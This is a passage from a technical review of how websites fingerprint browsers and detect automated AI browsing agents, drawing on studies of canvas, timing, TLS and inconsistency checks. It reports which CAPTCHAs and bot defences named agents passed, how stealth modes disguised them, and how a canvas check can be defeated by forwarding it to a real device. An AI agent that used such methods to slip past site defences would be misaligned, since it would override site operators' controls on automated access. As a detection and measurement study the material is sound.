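Google then sent challenges to 52 million clients in February 2015. The answers distinguished eight combinations of browser and operating system with a reported accuracy of 100%. This figure is higher than it would be on all traffic, because Bursztein and colleagues assumed the user-agent strings were true and analysed only groups of at least 10,000 clients that gave the same answer and the same string. That threshold would have excluded rare devices and most forgeries. Browser versions were much harder to separate, and the system confused 40.8% of the clients running Chrome 35 and 36 on Windows 7.

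The deployment caught a real attack in which programs guessed passwords on a login page under many different user-agent strings. Their canvas answers all matched PhantomJS, a browser without a window, running on Linux machines in Amazon's cloud. This is the most relevant result for AI agents, because a cloud agent may also claim to be a browser on a Mac or a Windows PC while running on a Linux server. An operator can defeat the challenge by forwarding it to a real device of the right kind and returning that device's answer.

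Canvas evidence has since become less reliable. Luo and colleagues report that Firefox's strict protection mode and Brave add random changes to canvas output, and that a stricter Firefox setting blocks scripts from reading it. A canvas result that matches no known device may therefore come from a person who values privacy.

WebGL, which gives pages access to the graphics processor, provides more direct clues. Scripts can read the names of the graphics hardware and its driver software, the supported extensions, and limits such as the maximum image size. Some rules for interpreting these values go out of date quickly. Schwarz and colleagues could recognise Windows from the name ANGLE, a graphics translation layer, but Chrome now also uses ANGLE on macOS and Linux, so the same rule would mistake those systems for Windows.

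They also found signs of virtual machines. Firefox reported VMware as the graphics vendor inside two common virtual-machine programs, and the screen could have an unusual size, such as 1920 by 944. They treated a processor count that wasn't a power of two, such as three, as another sign, but this is now poor evidence because many ordinary computers have six, ten or twelve cores.

A script can place words on the page and measure their width and height without reading any pixels. These dimensions depend on the fonts and the drawing code. In Tor Browser, for example, a standard heading was one pixel taller on Windows 10 than on Linux. Luo and colleagues found that Fingerprint now also measures emoji and mathematical formulas this way.

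In audio fingerprinting, a script generates a tone, processes it without playing it, and reads the resulting numbers, which can differ slightly between engines and processors. The security company HUMAN collects a hash of this output. Audio seems less useful than canvas for detecting a false operating system because it doesn't involve fonts or graphics hardware.

### What a commercial service checks now

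Luo and colleagues provide the best recent evidence of which signals matter in practice. They became customers of Fingerprint's service and changed 26 browser attributes one at a time in Chrome and Edge on both macOS and Windows. After each change, they recorded whether the service still recognised the browser and whether it reported tampering.

When the user-agent string named a different browser or operating system, the service gave a tampering score of about 0.99 out of 1, where anything above 0.5 counts as tampering. Changing the platform or vendor value that scripts can read also triggered a tampering report. But when Luo and colleagues changed only the version in the user-agent string, the service reported nothing and still recognised the browser. It seems to check broad facts, such as whether browser-specific objects match the browser named in the string. Checking exact versions would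 probably cause too many false alarms to be worthwhile.

Changing the canvas output didn't trigger a tampering report either. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the service uses canvas to identify device types the way Google did in 2015. They argue that services can't use hashed values to find contradictions within a fingerprint. That claim is too strong, because Google's system compared hashes with known values for each device type. It is true only for a hash the service has never linked to a device type, such as one from a canvas with random noise.

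These results describe one service, and other companies may use the same attributes differently. Luo and colleagues could read the data that four services sent to their own servers, and found between 65 and 132 attributes per visitor. The same data can help a service recognise a particular person's browser, a privacy risk discussed later.

In the same study, Luo and colleagues automated Chrome and used an extension to forge its attributes consistently, including the text that the altered functions return. This setup triggered neither bot nor tampering reports. A forger who keeps the real engine and changes only details that vary among genuine users leaves few contradictions for an engine check to find.

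### What timing can identify

Engines also differ in how fast they perform particular tasks. In 2011, Mowery, Bogenreif and colleagues timed 39 small programs in the browsers of 1,015 paid volunteers (*Fingerprinting Information in JavaScript Implementations*). They scaled the times to reduce the effect of each computer's overall speed, then compared each volunteer's pattern of relative speeds with an average pattern for each browser version.

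Accuracy was 98.2% for identifying browser families and 79.8% for exact versions. Most of the version errors confused one version of Chrome with another. Both figures are slightly inflated because the test data included the samples used to build the average patterns.

Operating systems and processors were much harder to identify. Among Firefox 3.6 users, 94% of whom had Windows, the method recognised 98.5% of the Windows machines but only two of the eight Linux machines. Always guessing Windows would have been nearly as accurate overall. The method identified the right processor family 45.3% of the time, often confusing models with similar designs.

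The whole test took about 190 seconds, most of which were deliberate pauses between programs. Mulazzani and colleagues' conformance tests could identify a browser in a fraction of a second without timing anything, so timing is a poor way to identify an engine. It is more useful for learning about the machine the browser runs on.

Schwarz and colleagues used timing to distinguish both systems and browsers. They wrote two nearly identical loops, one of which needed to hold one more number at a time. A 64-bit Intel-type processor could keep all the numbers in its fast internal storage, while the 32-bit version ran out of room and slowed down. Comparing the two loops distinguished 32-bit from 64-bit systems with over 98% accuracy. To identify the browser, they timed a growing list to see when the browser requested more memory. Chrome usually did so in steps of 512 kilobytes and Firefox in steps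 of one megabyte.

Two later studies tried to recognise individual machines. In *Clock Around the Clock* (2018), Sanchez-Rola, Santos and Balzarotti timed ordinary functions, such as cryptographic routines, to detect tiny differences between computers' internal clocks. Their installed program distinguished every computer in a set with identical hardware and software, even under different loads. A web version also outperformed the earlier web methods they compared it with. In *DrawnApart* (2022), Laor, Mehanna and colleagues used WebGL to measure small speed differences between the parts of a graphics processor. They tested more than 2,500 devices, and adding these measurements to an existing tracking method increased the median time it could follow a device by up to 67%. Both methods rely on an earlier measurement of the same machine, so they can show that it has returned but not that an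 AI agent is using it.

Three things make timing less reliable:

- **Coarser clocks.** After the Spectre attacks, which used precise timing to steal data from memory, browser makers reduced the precision of the clocks available to scripts. Repetition can partly overcome this. If an operation takes 50 nanoseconds on one machine and 60 on another, ten million repetitions take 0.5 and 0.6 seconds, and even Tor Browser's 100-millisecond clock could show the difference. The visitor has to wait longer, however, and may leave before the test ends.
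- **Load.** Other programs, power saving and background tabs all slow a test. Mowery and colleagues ran each program five times and kept the shortest time, since outside work can slow a browser but never push it past its top speed. This helps with short interruptions but not with a machine that is busy throughout.
- **Virtual machines.** Several virtual machines can share one physical computer, so the timings in one may depend on what the others are doing. A provider can also start an agent's next session on a different computer.

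A fingerprint of a cloud agent's machine identifies a server that may run something else an hour later. For a local agent, the fingerprint identifies the user's own computer and would be the same when the user browses by hand. The timing of clicks and keystrokes depends on how the agent acts as well as on the machine.

### When people and agents share an engine

Most current AI agents use Chromium or a browser built on it, and so do most people. If an agent runs ordinary Chrome and its user-agent string correctly identifies it, the results of every engine check match the string. The checks help only when the string lists a different engine, a very different version or the wrong kind of machine.

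Browsers that share an engine are harder to tell apart, as Microsoft Edge shows. In Schwarz and colleagues' study, Edge still had its own engine and differed from Chrome in 8,913 properties. Microsoft then rebuilt Edge on Chromium, starting with version 79. In Kalantari and colleagues' data, every Edge from that version on falls in the same group as the Chrome with the same version number. A finer test might still separate them, as it separated Brave from Chrome, because some companies change the features that scripts can see. An agent product with its own modified browser could be identified in the same way, at least until its maker removed the difference.

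An agent that drives an unmodified Chrome has the same engine as a person using Chrome, so engine differences can't identify it, although the software controlling it may leave other traces. Luo and colleagues cite an estimate that Chrome and Edge on Windows and macOS have 75% of the browser market, so a site that treated a Chromium engine as a sign of an agent would flag most of its human visitors.

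## What traces does automation software leave in a browser?

An agent that drives an ordinary copy of Chrome passes the engine checks, but it still needs software to turn the model's decisions into clicks and page loads. That software and the machine it runs on can both leave traces in the browser.

### How a program controls a browser

Automation frameworks mostly control browsers through one of two channels. One is WebDriver, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard. A program sends a command, such as opening an address or clicking a button, and the browser carries it out and returns the result. The other is the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which Chrome's debugging tools also use. A framework connected through CDP can load pages, run scripts and receive reports of events inside the page, including messages that scripts write to the browser's console. Puppeteer, Playwright and Selenium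 all use CDP to control Chromium-based browsers, according to DataDome's *How New Headless Chrome & the CDP Signal Are Impacting Bot Detection*, last updated in June 2024.

AI agents use the same frameworks. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) reports that every agent the company examined ran on Selenium, Playwright or Puppeteer, most often Playwright.

A page can't read the commands on either channel. It can only notice what they change in the browser.

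### The flag that browsers set themselves

Scripts can read a browser property called `navigator.webdriver`. The draft WebDriver standard (W3C, 2017) requires browsers to return true for this property while they are under remote control, partly to help sites limit floods of automated requests.

The flag depends on the browser's cooperation. *Intent to Implement & Ship* (Shekyan, 2017) proposed it for Chrome as a standard way for a "co-operating user agent" to tell a site that it is automated, replacing the indirect tests developers were using. According to the patch note in Mozilla's *Bug 1169290*, the flag isn't a foolproof way to detect automation. Chrome sets it mainly based on how the browser was launched, for example in headless mode (MDN, *Navigator*), so its value doesn't always show whether a program is in control at that moment.

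The `navigator.webdriver` flag has become less useful for detecting AI agents. DataDome's *How Browser Vendors Are Quietly Making Automation Harder to Detect* describes a change in Playwright 1.53.0, which Microsoft released in June 2025. The flag was true in ordinary Playwright tests but false when an AI agent used Playwright MCP, a connector that offers browser actions to language models. DataDome presents this as a break with the WebDriver standard, which is debatable because Playwright controls Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP) rather than WebDriver. The flag may still be true for an agent whose harness calls the ordinary Playwright library.

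A value of true is therefore strong evidence of automation, while false is almost no evidence of a person.

### A side effect of the control channel

For several years, sites could detect CDP with a few lines of script, even when a bot had hidden the flag.

1. The framework asks Chrome to report events from the page's scripts, including console messages.
2. The page's script creates an error object and attaches a small function that runs if anything reads the error's stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the error.
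3. The script writes the error to the console.
4. If nothing is listening, Chrome leaves the stack trace unread. If a framework is listening, Chrome prepares a description of the error to send, reads the stack trace and so runs the function.

The test also caught people who had Chrome's developer tools open, because those tools listen to the same events.

This CDP test stopped working after two changes to Chrome's V8 engine on 7 and 9 May 2025. Castle's *Why a classic CDP bot detection signal suddenly stopped working* explains that when V8 prepares an error for display, it now skips functions attached by the page. According to DataDome, the engineer who wrote the patches listed CDP detection among the misuses the patches should prevent. Carefully disguised frameworks already avoided the test, so the change mainly helped simpler bots. Castle, which sells bot detection, says that other CDP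 traces remain in some setups.

### Injected code and helper extensions

Frameworks may also add variables to a page. Selenium has used names such as `window._selenium`, and PhantomJS left `window.callPhantom`. These variables would not normally appear in an ordinary browser.

*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) classifies the browser properties that sites read according to how specific they are to automation. It identifies 28 that are useful only for detecting automation, including `navigator.webdriver`. Others, such as the list of plugins, are also useful for ordinary fingerprinting. The user-agent string is more general, so a site that reads it may not be looking for bots. Of the sites scanned successfully, 34% read `navigator.webdriver` and 46% read at least one of the 28 properties.

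Many checks for automation software stay in use after they go out of date. In *Web Runner 2049* (2020), Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues ran the checks of commercial anti-bot services on their own copies of Selenium. Most of the checks no longer worked on recent versions, although `navigator.webdriver` still revealed Selenium in Chrome.

Some traces identify a particular product. HUMAN Security found that the agent Genspark inserted an element named `genspark-float-bar` into every page it opened. The browser used by Manus contained a helper extension that a page could detect by requesting one of the extension's files. These traces are much better evidence of the product than a general Playwright trace, but the maker can easily rename or remove them, and a person could imitate Genspark by adding an element with the same name to a page.

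### What changed in headless Chrome

Google first shipped headless Chrome, a mode that runs without a window and suits servers, in Chrome 59 as a separate browser inside the same program. It had its own bugs and lacked features such as extensions, so sites could check for the missing features.

In 2023, Chrome 112 introduced a new headless mode that uses the ordinary browser's code and creates windows without displaying them. Kvitek (2024) announced in *Removing --headless=old from Chrome* that Chrome 132 would drop the old headless mode, which survives as a separate program called chrome-headless-shell. Tests for features missing from the old mode can still detect this program, but not the new mode. According to DataDome, new headless Chrome has almost the same fingerprint as ordinary Chrome.

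By default, headless Chrome still puts the name HeadlessChrome in its user-agent string and client hints, and many sites act on it. Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites in February and March 2026, using Playwright without stealth measures. Sites blocked headless Chromium on 15.2% of visits, compared with 7.2% for Chromium with a visible window. They blocked Firefox on 6.8% of visits, with or without a visible window.

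Of the sites that blocked only headless Chromium, 75% did so because of the browser name in the headers, which a client can change freely. The other 25% seem to have used a deeper check.

### Marks of a server

A cloud agent's browser usually runs on a rented Linux machine with no screen, and this affects values that scripts can read.

| Mark | Why a server has it | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
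| Few fonts | A minimal Linux system includes only a handful | People with a new Linux installation, or a browser that hides fonts |
| Software graphics, such as SwiftShader | Without a graphics processor, the main processor draws the page | People using remote desktops or PCs with faulty graphics drivers |
| Very low or high core count | Providers rent out small slices of large machines | Owners of old laptops or powerful workstations |
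| Fixed window size, such as 1280 × 720 | The framework uses its default size | Anyone whose window happens to be that size |
| Clock set to UTC | Administrators often leave servers on universal time | People whose privacy settings hide their time zone |

None of these marks is good evidence by itself. A visitor with all five is probably using a server, but could also be an employee whose company provides remote desktops. Repetition across visitors is more informative. If hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers have the same short font list, graphics name and window size, they probably share one machine image. A local agent has these marks only if the user's own computer does.

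### The inconsistency test

An operator can hide that a browser runs on a server by changing the values that scripts read, but a changed value may conflict with one that the operator did not change. An inconsistency test looks for these conflicts.

1. Collect attributes from the visitor's headers, scripts and IP address.
2. Work out the claimed device, browser and operating system from the user-agent string.
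3. Check pairs of attributes against rules about which values can occur together.
4. Find earlier visits with the same cookie, and check whether a value has changed that should stay fixed, such as the number of processor cores.
5. Flag the visit if a rule fails, or add the failure to a risk score.

For example, a genuine iPhone reports that its screen can track five fingers at once. The rule is:

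`if device = iPhone and touch points ≠ 5, then flag`

Suppose a visitor's user-agent string identifies it as an iPhone, but its script values show no touch points and a screen of 1920 × 1080. The missing touch points fail one rule, and the screen size fails a second because no iPhone has that resolution. A visitor that reported five touch points and a real iPhone's screen size would pass both rules, but it might still fail on a later visit if the same cookie arrived with six processor cores instead of four.

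Like the engine checks, this test detects altered or unusual attributes, not automation.

### Early tests on privacy tools and commercial services

*FP-Scanner* (Vastel, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2018) tested this approach on privacy tools that alter fingerprints. The program checked the operating system first, then the browser, the device type and finally the canvas drawing. To check the operating system, it compared the claimed system with values such as the platform, graphics names and fonts.

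FP-Scanner correctly classified all 147 fingerprints in its test set, 137 of which had been altered by one of seven kinds of countermeasure. Two existing tools, FingerprintJS2 and Augur, scored 45%. Labeling every fingerprint as altered would have scored 93%, which makes the perfect score less impressive. The ten unaltered fingerprints are also far too few to measure false alarms.

FP-Scanner could often work out what a tool was hiding. It always recovered the browser family and the operating system family by using attributes that are harder to forge, with a majority vote for the operating system. It could only narrow the browser version to a range. Some of its tests have since stopped working, including one that relied on Firefox features for recognising Windows versions.

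Amin Azad and colleagues studied 15 commercial anti-bot services. Fourteen used fingerprinting scripts, but only three had scripts that checked for mismatched attributes. To see what the services blocked, the researchers ran bots against their own test site and real customers' sites, where the bots attacked only accounts the researchers had created.

Simple bots failed on more than 75% of the protected sites. Bots running in browsers that attackers rarely automate, such as Safari on a Mac and Chrome on an Android phone, got past the protection on up to 82% of them. One service gave automated Safari a risk score of 17 out of 100, compared with 70 to 88 for browsers controlled by Selenium. The services seem to have detected the tools that attackers used most, rather than automation in general.

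### Half a million purchased visits

*FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested inconsistency rules on bots designed to look human. The researchers bought traffic from 20 sellers who advertised it as realistic, and gave each seller a web address containing a different random string. Ordinary visitors wouldn't know these strings, so the researchers could be confident that every recorded visit was automated and could tell which seller had sent it. They recorded 507,080 requests from September to November 2023.

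To find rules, the researchers grouped attributes by screen, device, browser and location. Within each group, they counted how many values of one attribute appeared with each value of another. For example, iPhones come in 12 screen resolutions, but requests labeled as coming from iPhones had 83. The researchers used high counts to find likely forgeries, then picked out the impossible combinations.

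Location data also conflicted. One seller promised European visitors, and 99.83% of its requests had IP addresses in time zones that matched Europe, but only 56% had browser clocks set to a matching time zone.

The rules caught many visits that two commercial detectors had missed:

| Detector | Bots caught alone | With pair rules | With changes over time | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 55.44% | 76.04% | 56.53% | 76.88% |
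| BotD | 47.07% | 70.33% | 48.09% | 70.86% |

Nearly all the gain came from conflicts within a single visit. Checks over time added about one percentage point, and a bot can evade the cookie-based ones by deleting its cookies.

When Venugopalan and colleagues built the rules from 80% of the requests and tested them on the rest, detection fell by less than half a percentage point. This shows the rules work on new requests from sellers already in the data, but a new seller may forge attributes differently. The weakest result in the study came from a seller that sent only 382 requests, of which DataDome caught 2.88% on its own and 7.59% with the rules.

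To measure false alarms, Venugopalan and colleagues shared a separate address with students at their university. The rules flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests, or about 70. The researchers suspect that some students were experimenting with false user-agent strings, which would make the rate lower for ordinary visitors. But they didn't confirm this, and students at one university are a narrow sample.

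Some of the published rules are also too strict. One treats a Mac with 48 processor cores as impossible, but Apple sold a 24-core Mac Pro that appears to software as having 48. Another treats touch support on a Mac as a conflict. Safari on an iPad often identifies itself as a Mac, so this rule could flag ordinary iPads, although the researchers' iPad caused no false alarm.

They also tested five privacy tools with 300 requests. The rules flagged every request from Tor Browser because the browser's time zone didn't match the IP address's location. Brave passed the pair rules but triggered several alarms over time because it changed the reported memory and core count while keeping the same cookie. Safari and two ad blockers triggered no alarms. DataDome alone flagged all the Tor requests and 41% of the Brave requests, so the problem isn't unique to these rules. A later section covers how such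 errors affect users.

### Why a disguise can make a browser easier to recognise

Changing one attribute can move a browser from a large group to a tiny one. Many people use Chrome on Windows, but Apple stopped making Safari for Windows years ago. A Chrome user on Windows who changes only the browser name to Safari ends up with a combination that almost nobody else has.

The way a value was changed can also be visible. A browser's text for a built-in function normally contains "native code". If an extension has replaced the function, the browser may return the extension's code instead. Vastel and colleagues recognised Brave this way in 2018.

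Vastel and colleagues found that the noise Canvas Defender, a browser extension, adds to canvas drawings could itself work as an identifier. The extension used the same four random numbers for every drawing until the user asked for new ones. With about 2.56 million possible combinations and 21,000 Chrome users, each user had only about a 0.8% chance of sharing a combination with anyone else. Vastel and colleagues describe this figure as the chance that at least two users share a combination, which would be far higher, but the error doesn't change their conclusion.

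Canvas Defender is a clear counterexample to Venugopalan and colleagues' argument that changing any attribute makes a person harder to track, even if a site notices the change. Their argument works better for tools with many users who all show the same values, such as Firefox's fingerprinting protection. A site can detect that protection, but this reveals only that the visitor belongs to a large group.

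A bot operator who hides a well-known flag removes one trace but may leave evidence of the change. Copying all the values of a real device avoids many conflicts, but the copied values must still agree with the browser's engine, graphics, network address and earlier visits. Using a real device avoids forgery but costs more at scale. For AI agents in particular, Fayolle and colleagues found that stealth measures often made detection easier, as the next section describes.

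## How well do technical fingerprints tell current AI agents apart?

Two 2026 studies sent current agents to purpose-built websites and tried to identify each one from the technical traces it left. Both had nearly perfect scores when they combined all their evidence. The results for single layers are more useful because they show which part of an agent's setup each trace comes from.

### Twelve tools on ten websites

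Fayolle and colleagues built ten nearly identical websites, nine of them behind one or more bot defences. Each page had a unique ID, a clock and a form for writing a short post. The researchers told each agent to open a site, publish a post under an invented name and report the page's ID. The ID let them match the visit to its browser attributes, server log and network packets.

They tested three simple download programs (curl, wget and scrapy), three automation frameworks (Selenium, Playwright and Puppeteer) and six agents:

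- OpenClaw, an open-source agent that ran on the researchers' computers and controlled their copy of Chrome.
- Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.
- Crawl4AI, an open-source crawler that uses a language model to extract content.
- Browser Use, which connects a language model to a browser and runs either locally or in its maker's cloud.
- ChatGPT agent, in OpenAI's cloud.
- Skyvern, a cloud agent that finds buttons and forms in screenshots.

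Ordinary assistants such as Gemini and Perplexity were left out because they mostly fetched pages with simple HTTP requests, which made them trivial to detect.

The tools and people made 1,449 visits between 28 January and 24 February 2026, and 1,383 of these produced usable browser data. Only 40 visits came from people, and the researchers made all of them on the same two Linux computers that ran the local tools.

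### Scoring a distinctive value

To find the traits that identify a tool, Fayolle and colleagues gave each observed value a V-score:

`V = P(value | this tool) × (1 − P(value | all other tools))`

The first factor is high if the tool nearly always shows the value. The second is high if other tools, and people, rarely do.

Browser Use's cloud version, for example, sent its usual JA4 code in 126 of 128 handshakes (0.984). The same code appeared in 116 of the other 1,230 handshakes (0.094), so its V-score is 0.984 × (1 − 0.094), or 0.89. All 116 came from Browser Use's stealth mode. If the researchers had counted the two modes as one tool, the score would have been about 0.98.

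A V-score depends on what else is in the comparison. ChatGPT agent's screen size, 1280 × 960, scored a perfect 1 because nothing else in the study had it, but a person with an old monitor might use the same size.

### What each layer could separate

The researchers then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 80% of the visits and tested it on the rest. They left out the simple download programs and repeated the process ten times.

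| Evidence | F1 score |
|---|---|
| IP address and network owner | 0.540 |
| TLS handshake (JA4) | 0.415 |
| IP address and TLS together | 0.791 |
| Browser attributes and headers | 0.931 |
| All layers | 0.993 |

IP addresses couldn't separate the local agents from each other or from people, because they all used the same networks. Combining the IP address with the handshake identified every cloud agent but still mixed up the local ones.

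With browser attributes, the only confusion left was between Browser Use's ordinary cloud mode and its stealth mode. Their browsers were nearly identical, but hosting companies owned 2% of the addresses in the ordinary mode and 98% in the stealth mode. The rise from 0.931 to 0.993 therefore probably came mostly from telling apart two ways of routing one product's traffic.

The test visits also came from the same tools, machines and weeks as the training visits, so the 0.993 score measures how well the classifier recognises setups it was trained on.

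### What identified ChatGPT agent, Skyvern and Crawl4AI

ChatGPT agent was one of the two easiest tools to recognise. Every visit reported 13 processor cores and the same screen size, and most of the script's permission checks, such as the one for camera access, failed. All 65 of its handshakes had a JA4 code that no other tool produced. It also signed its requests, so a site that verifies the signature doesn't need the other evidence.

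The other was Skyvern, the only tool that used Microsoft Edge. It reported 32 cores on nearly every visit. Many people use Edge, but few run it on Linux with 32 cores, so the combination is much more distinctive than the browser name alone.

Crawl4AI was recognisable because its attributes contradicted each other. It ran Chromium 145 on Linux, but its user-agent string usually identified it as an older Chrome on Windows. A script could still read the real version from `navigator.userAgentData`, which supplies the browser's details separately from the string. Crawl4AI also had an unusual screen size, 1080 × 600.

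### Why cloud agents were easier

A cloud agent typically runs on near-identical machines, so its visits tend to repeat the same browser build, screen size and permissions. Most of the cloud agents also had a main JA4 code that nothing else in the study shared. Local agents used the browser already on the researchers' computers, so they had the same handshake, version and core count as that browser.

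Hiding the data-centre address made little difference, because Skyvern could still be identified by its browser. The service routes traffic through home connections, so its visits came through 34 networks, and hosting companies owned only 1% of the addresses.

Some of the differences between local agents and people may come from the test setup. The most common screen size was 2560 × 1440 for people and 1920 × 1080 for Claude for Chrome, OpenClaw and local Browser Use. A classifier could have used that difference, which shows only the screen or window setting in use. Wang and colleagues found that some local agents shared browser fingerprints, while other agents stood out because of their remote machines or customised properties.

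### Which defences the agents passed

The nine protected sites used seven defences and two combinations of them. The single defences were robots.txt, a filter on user-agent names, Google's reCAPTCHA v3, the Prosopo CAPTCHA, Anubis (which makes the browser solve a small calculation), Cloudflare's Turnstile check and Cloudflare's general bot blocking. Combination A consisted of robots.txt, the name filter, Prosopo and Anubis. Combination B consisted of robots.txt, the name filter and the two Cloudflare defences.

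| Agent | Passed, of nine | Stopped by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 9 | None |
| Claude for Chrome with Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | None |
| Claude for Chrome with Opus 4.5 | 7 | Prosopo, A |
| ChatGPT agent | 7 | Turnstile, B |
| Browser Use, local | 7 | Prosopo, A |
| Browser Use, cloud | 6 or 7, depending on the model | Prosopo, A, and B with one model |
| Browser Use, cloud stealth | 4 | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Cloudflare bot blocking, A, B |
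| Skyvern | 6 | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, A |
| Crawl4AI | 5 | Prosopo, Cloudflare bot blocking, A, B |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | 4 | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, Turnstile, A, B |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" | 6 | reCAPTCHA, Prosopo, A |

Some passes are weak evidence that an agent evaded detection. Any client can ignore robots.txt, and Cloudflare's general blocking admitted curl, apparently because it targets data centres and the researchers were on university networks. Some failures were refusals by the agent. Claude for Chrome declined to solve the Prosopo CAPTCHA in 20 attempts, and the study counted those as blocked.

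OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome passed all the defences, but the classifier still identified them from their browser attributes.

### Why stealth modes often backfired

Browser Use passed six or seven defences in its ordinary cloud mode but only four in stealth mode. Its browser attributes hardly changed between the two. The main difference was that stealth mode connected from data-centre addresses with poor reputations, while the ordinary mode used home connections. Fayolle and colleagues couldn't tell whether stealth mode was set up this way by mistake. Stealth mode did worse because of its routing, so the result is little evidence of whether disguising a browser works.

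Crawl4AI is a better test of disguise. Its stealth mode changed the user-agent string (to Chrome 95 on Windows in some visits) and supplied a false referring page on another website. It also returned "default" when a script queried the notification permission, a value that this query never returns in a genuine browser. A site could use that value to recognise Crawl4AI even if it had never detected it without stealth mode.

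Crawl4AI's "undetected" mode did slightly better than its default. It got past Cloudflare's general blocking and combination B, which had stopped the default mode, but failed reCAPTCHA, which the default mode had passed. But its user-agent string lacked the phrase "(KHTML, like Gecko)", which Chrome includes, and this was enough to give it a V-score of 1.

Stealth modes therefore raised detectability in most of these comparisons, though not all.

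### Six agents, 30 runs each

Kang and colleagues built MARK, a system that adds request timing and behaviour to the network evidence. They ran six agents 30 times each: Microsoft's AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, OpenAI's Operator, and the computer-use versions of Claude and Gemini. AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern all used GPT-5-mini, so differences between those three came from the harness, browser or machine.

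In each run, the agent visited seven pages with small tests of how it reads them. On one, a button appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. On another, a confirmation arrived after a delay of 1.5 to 3 seconds. For comparison, 30 people completed the same pages, all on the researchers' laptop, and three traditional crawlers made 30 visits each.

The classifier was another collection of decision trees. It used 108 features from behaviour, 35 from HTTP headers, 29 from TLS and HTTP/2, and nine from timing. In each of 30 rounds, Kang and colleagues held back one run per agent for testing and trained the classifier on the rest. They released results in June 2026 and revised them on 12 November, after running the site again from October.

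| Evidence | F1 in June | F1 in November |
|---|---|---|
| Request timing | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| TLS and HTTP/2 | 0.725 | 0.744 |
| HTTP headers | 0.799 | 0.790 |
| Behaviour | 0.875 | 1.000 |

The network scores barely changed, but the ranking of timing and behaviour reversed, so both perfect scores are hard to trust as general results. Kang and colleagues warn that timing depends on the speed of the model, the network and the task.

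Behaviour depends on the test site. In June, Claude, Gemini and Skyvern skipped the seventh page, the last on a list, in all 30 runs. Because the behavioural features recorded which pages a visitor opened, this habit could have helped identify the agents, but it wouldn't help on a site without such a list.

Other behavioural differences seem more likely to carry over. Skyvern moved the mouse much further than the other agents, Browser Use didn't move it at all, and Gemini typed the most. These traits come from how a harness turns decisions into actions, although a new model or release could change them.

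### After three requests

A site that wants to block an agent has to identify it before the session ends. In the June version, the combined features reached an average F1 of just over 0.6 after three requests, compared with 0.971 for complete runs. A single page load may account for all three requests, since the browser also fetches the page's script and other files.

Timing was almost useless early on because the first few requests were too few to show a pattern. TLS and headers provided most of the early evidence, and behaviour became more useful as the visitor typed and clicked. An F1 of 0.6 is well above chance for this many classes. It is too low to justify blocking anyone, but it could justify monitoring a session more closely.

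### Why Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT looked alike

The average scores don't show how poorly the June classifier identified Gemini. It scored 0.000 with TLS features alone and 0.105 with headers alone, because it confused Gemini with Claude. In November, network traffic from ChatGPT's agent also looked much like traffic from these two.

Claude and Gemini may have looked alike in Kang and colleagues' test because both used the same browser. This is a simpler explanation than the one the researchers suggested in June, that the two agents share a back-end system. Anthropic and Google both offer computer use through an interface in which the model returns an action and the developer supplies the browser that carries it out. Both agents' client hints named HeadlessChrome in every request, as headless Chromium does by default. If the researchers supplied the same browser for both agents, the handshake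 would come from their copy of Chromium, whichever model chose the clicks.

This also means "Claude" has no single fingerprint. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, Claude for Chrome ran as an extension in a normal browser window and had that browser's version and cookies. A check for HeadlessChrome would detect the Claude agent in Kang and colleagues' study but miss the extension.

Hardware can make agents look alike too. Chromium's cipher order depends on whether the processor has AES instructions, because AES is slower than ChaCha20 without them. Nearly all current PCs and servers have them, so agents on ordinary machines usually send the same order. A list that starts with ChaCha20 suggests a cheap phone or a virtual machine that hides the instructions. The order can change if the operator moves the agent to other hardware.

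*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) points out that the agent frameworks Browser Use, Skyvern and Browserbase's Stagehand all act on pages through Playwright or a nearly identical route. Products that share this route can trigger the same kinds of events on a page even when different companies make them.

The key-exchange method a browser uses can show roughly how old it is. Chrome 131, released in November 2024, replaced the experimental Kyber768 method with the standardised ML-KEM. In the June data, Kyber768 still appeared in 36% of HTTP/2 connections from each of AutoGen and Browser Use, but in 1% or less of those from Claude and Gemini. Some AutoGen and Browser Use runs therefore probably used browser builds well over a year old, and an update would remove the difference.

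### Two fingerprints that appear in both studies

Comparing the two datasets changes the meaning of two results in Kang and colleagues' June version.

Kang and colleagues considered Skyvern uniquely identifiable partly because its usual TLS handshake had 17 extensions and the extension hash b6f405a00624, while the other agents' handshakes had 16 and the hash d8a2da3f94cd. Fayolle and colleagues recorded both hashes, and their breakdown shows that the two handshakes differ only by pre_shared_key, the extension for resumed sessions. The extra extension therefore shows that Skyvern's browser was returning to a site it had recently contacted, which a person's Chrome can also do.

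The second concerns OpenAI. In June, 39% of Operator's HTTP/2 connections had a JA4 code beginning t13d2812h2. The 28 is the number of ciphers and the 12 is the number of extensions, but Kang and colleagues took the 28 as the number of extensions and concluded that Operator was using Firefox. The Firefox handshakes that Fayolle and colleagues recorded over TCP had 17 ciphers and 17 extensions. Every ChatGPT agent handshake in that same study had the prefix seen in Operator's traffic, so the prefix almost certainly belongs to OpenAI's own setup.

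That handshake doesn't look like Chrome's either. It includes the encrypt_then_mac extension. Curl, wget and scrapy also sent this extension, but none of the recorded browsers did. Fayolle and colleagues suggest that OpenAI chose broad compatibility with older websites. The handshake could also come from a relay that decrypts the browser's traffic. A relay would also be a convenient place to add signatures, but neither study confirms that one exists.

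Kang and colleagues also treated an HTTP/2 priority weight as a sign of different Chrome builds, but the agents may have been requesting different kinds of file. The weight on one early request was usually 256 for Claude, 220 for Browser Use and 110 for Skyvern. Chrome sets these weights according to how urgently it needs a file, and all three values are levels on the same scale.

### Checking the navigation rule

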